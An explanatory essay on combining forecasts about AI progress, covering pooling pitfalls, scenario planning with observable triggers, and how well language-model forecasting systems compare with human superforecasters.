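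### What can go wrong with a pooled number

The weights are still judgements even when expressed as numbers, but writing them down lets other people see them and try their own. Two readers who disagree about the trend's weight can find out that their disagreement changes the combined forecast by six percentage points, and then decide whether that matters.

A more worrying possibility is that past errors won't repeat. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten described how top forecasters, both human and AI, had underestimated AI every year. That summer, for instance, they had given AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026. Some of the experts consulted for the post weren't especially concerned, because AI abilities tend to rise together, so several years of misses might be one big mistake. If so, the next mistake could be in the other direction, and anyone who had learned to adjust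 every forecast upwards would make it worse. This is a weak objection to the 85% for eight-hour tasks, which AI can already do or nearly do, but a much stronger one to making a panel's AGI date 20 years earlier because the panel was wrong about mathematics exams.

Averages can also hide a basic disagreement about how AI will develop. Suppose half of the forecasters think AI will soon accelerate its own development, and give a 90% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. The other half think bottlenecks will prevent that acceleration, and give a 10% chance. Both pooling methods give 50%, which is far from what either group believes.

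A plain average is appropriate here because only one of the two pictures can be true, so the forecasters don't each hold a share of the evidence. But a reader who keeps only the resulting 50% won't know how far to move it when new evidence arrives, so it is better to keep the two pictures separate and ask what each implies for the near future. Suppose agents have an 80% chance of finishing month-long projects by the end of 2027 if the fast picture is right, and a 20% chance if the slow one is. If they succeed, a reader who began undecided should now give the fast picture 80%, and the chance of the superhuman researcher rises to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. If they don't, it falls to 26%.

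### When to plan for several scenarios

A single probability is enough for a decision with a clear threshold. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss, it is worth buying whenever the chance of the loss is above 10%. Estimates of 73%, 79% and 85% all lead to the same purchase, so there is no point in refining them.

Scenarios are better than a single combined forecast when the right action in one future is wrong in another and a compromise suits neither. A software company might need many junior programmers if agents stay unreliable, and hardly any if agents become excellent. Hiring half as many because the chance is 50% could leave it with too few in the first case and too many in the second. It would do better to hire on short contracts and decide in advance what evidence would change the plan. Scenarios are also better when a mistake would do serious harm or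 be hard to undo, even if its probability is low.

Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They recommend tying plans to observable triggers, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. The 50% trigger would need a more independent measure than Anthropic's rating of its own research.

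Planners also want to know what would make an outcome more or less likely, which a probability alone doesn't show. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a professional forecaster's account of AI competitors, de Neufville (2026) considers this omission the main weakness of human forecasting to date. Convening a panel to assess every option is slow and expensive, and he hopes AI forecasters will make such assessments cheap.

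### Can AI forecasting systems do the weighing?

Several companies now sell forecasting systems that use language models. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to analyse their reasoning and produce a final number.

In July 2026 this system, Cassi, led a group of AI systems that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the ForecastBench test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which gives no reason to reject equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. Cassi was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which need more judgement than questions about data series such as share prices.

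The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with today's systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. It also notes that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A system that copies the market adds nothing to a pool that already includes the market. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an obvious interest in the outcome, but these are fair criticisms. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

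*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than the top ten, trailing by 12 points, which illustrates why weights should depend on past accuracy. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

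An AI won a season of the separate Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup has only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warns that luck plays a large part in such contests. Still, because the two comparisons had similar results, it is reasonable to treat the best systems as roughly equal to skilled people on short-term questions.

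Forecasts about agents in 2030 look years ahead, and many are conditional. Astral Codex Ten's November post says that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Questions about cause are even harder. If a system predicts more AI accidents in years when governments restrict AI, that may only mean that governments act after accidents.

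AI systems have also tended to underestimate AI, as people have. According to the experts in the post, telling a system to adopt the AI Futures Project's view doesn't help, because the system merely raises every AI-related number without working out the consequences. Nobody has tested how well these systems forecast several years ahead.

Different chatbots tend to make similar errors, so asking several of them doesn't solve these problems. Spiro gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By Kahn's formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so it is worth also asking for the chance that an event *won't* happen. Spiro's paper is a preprint about older models, and some models' training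 data probably included some answers, though the correlation was just as high without the questions suspected of this.

These systems are more useful for gathering evidence than for supplying another forecast. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, says a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and that Preseen's agent once read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question. A reader could have one collect every dated forecast of eight-hour tasks, check the exact wording of each, and find out which rely on METR. But the system will probably have read LEAP's survey and METR's trend by then, so adding its own probability for 2030 to the pool would count both twice.
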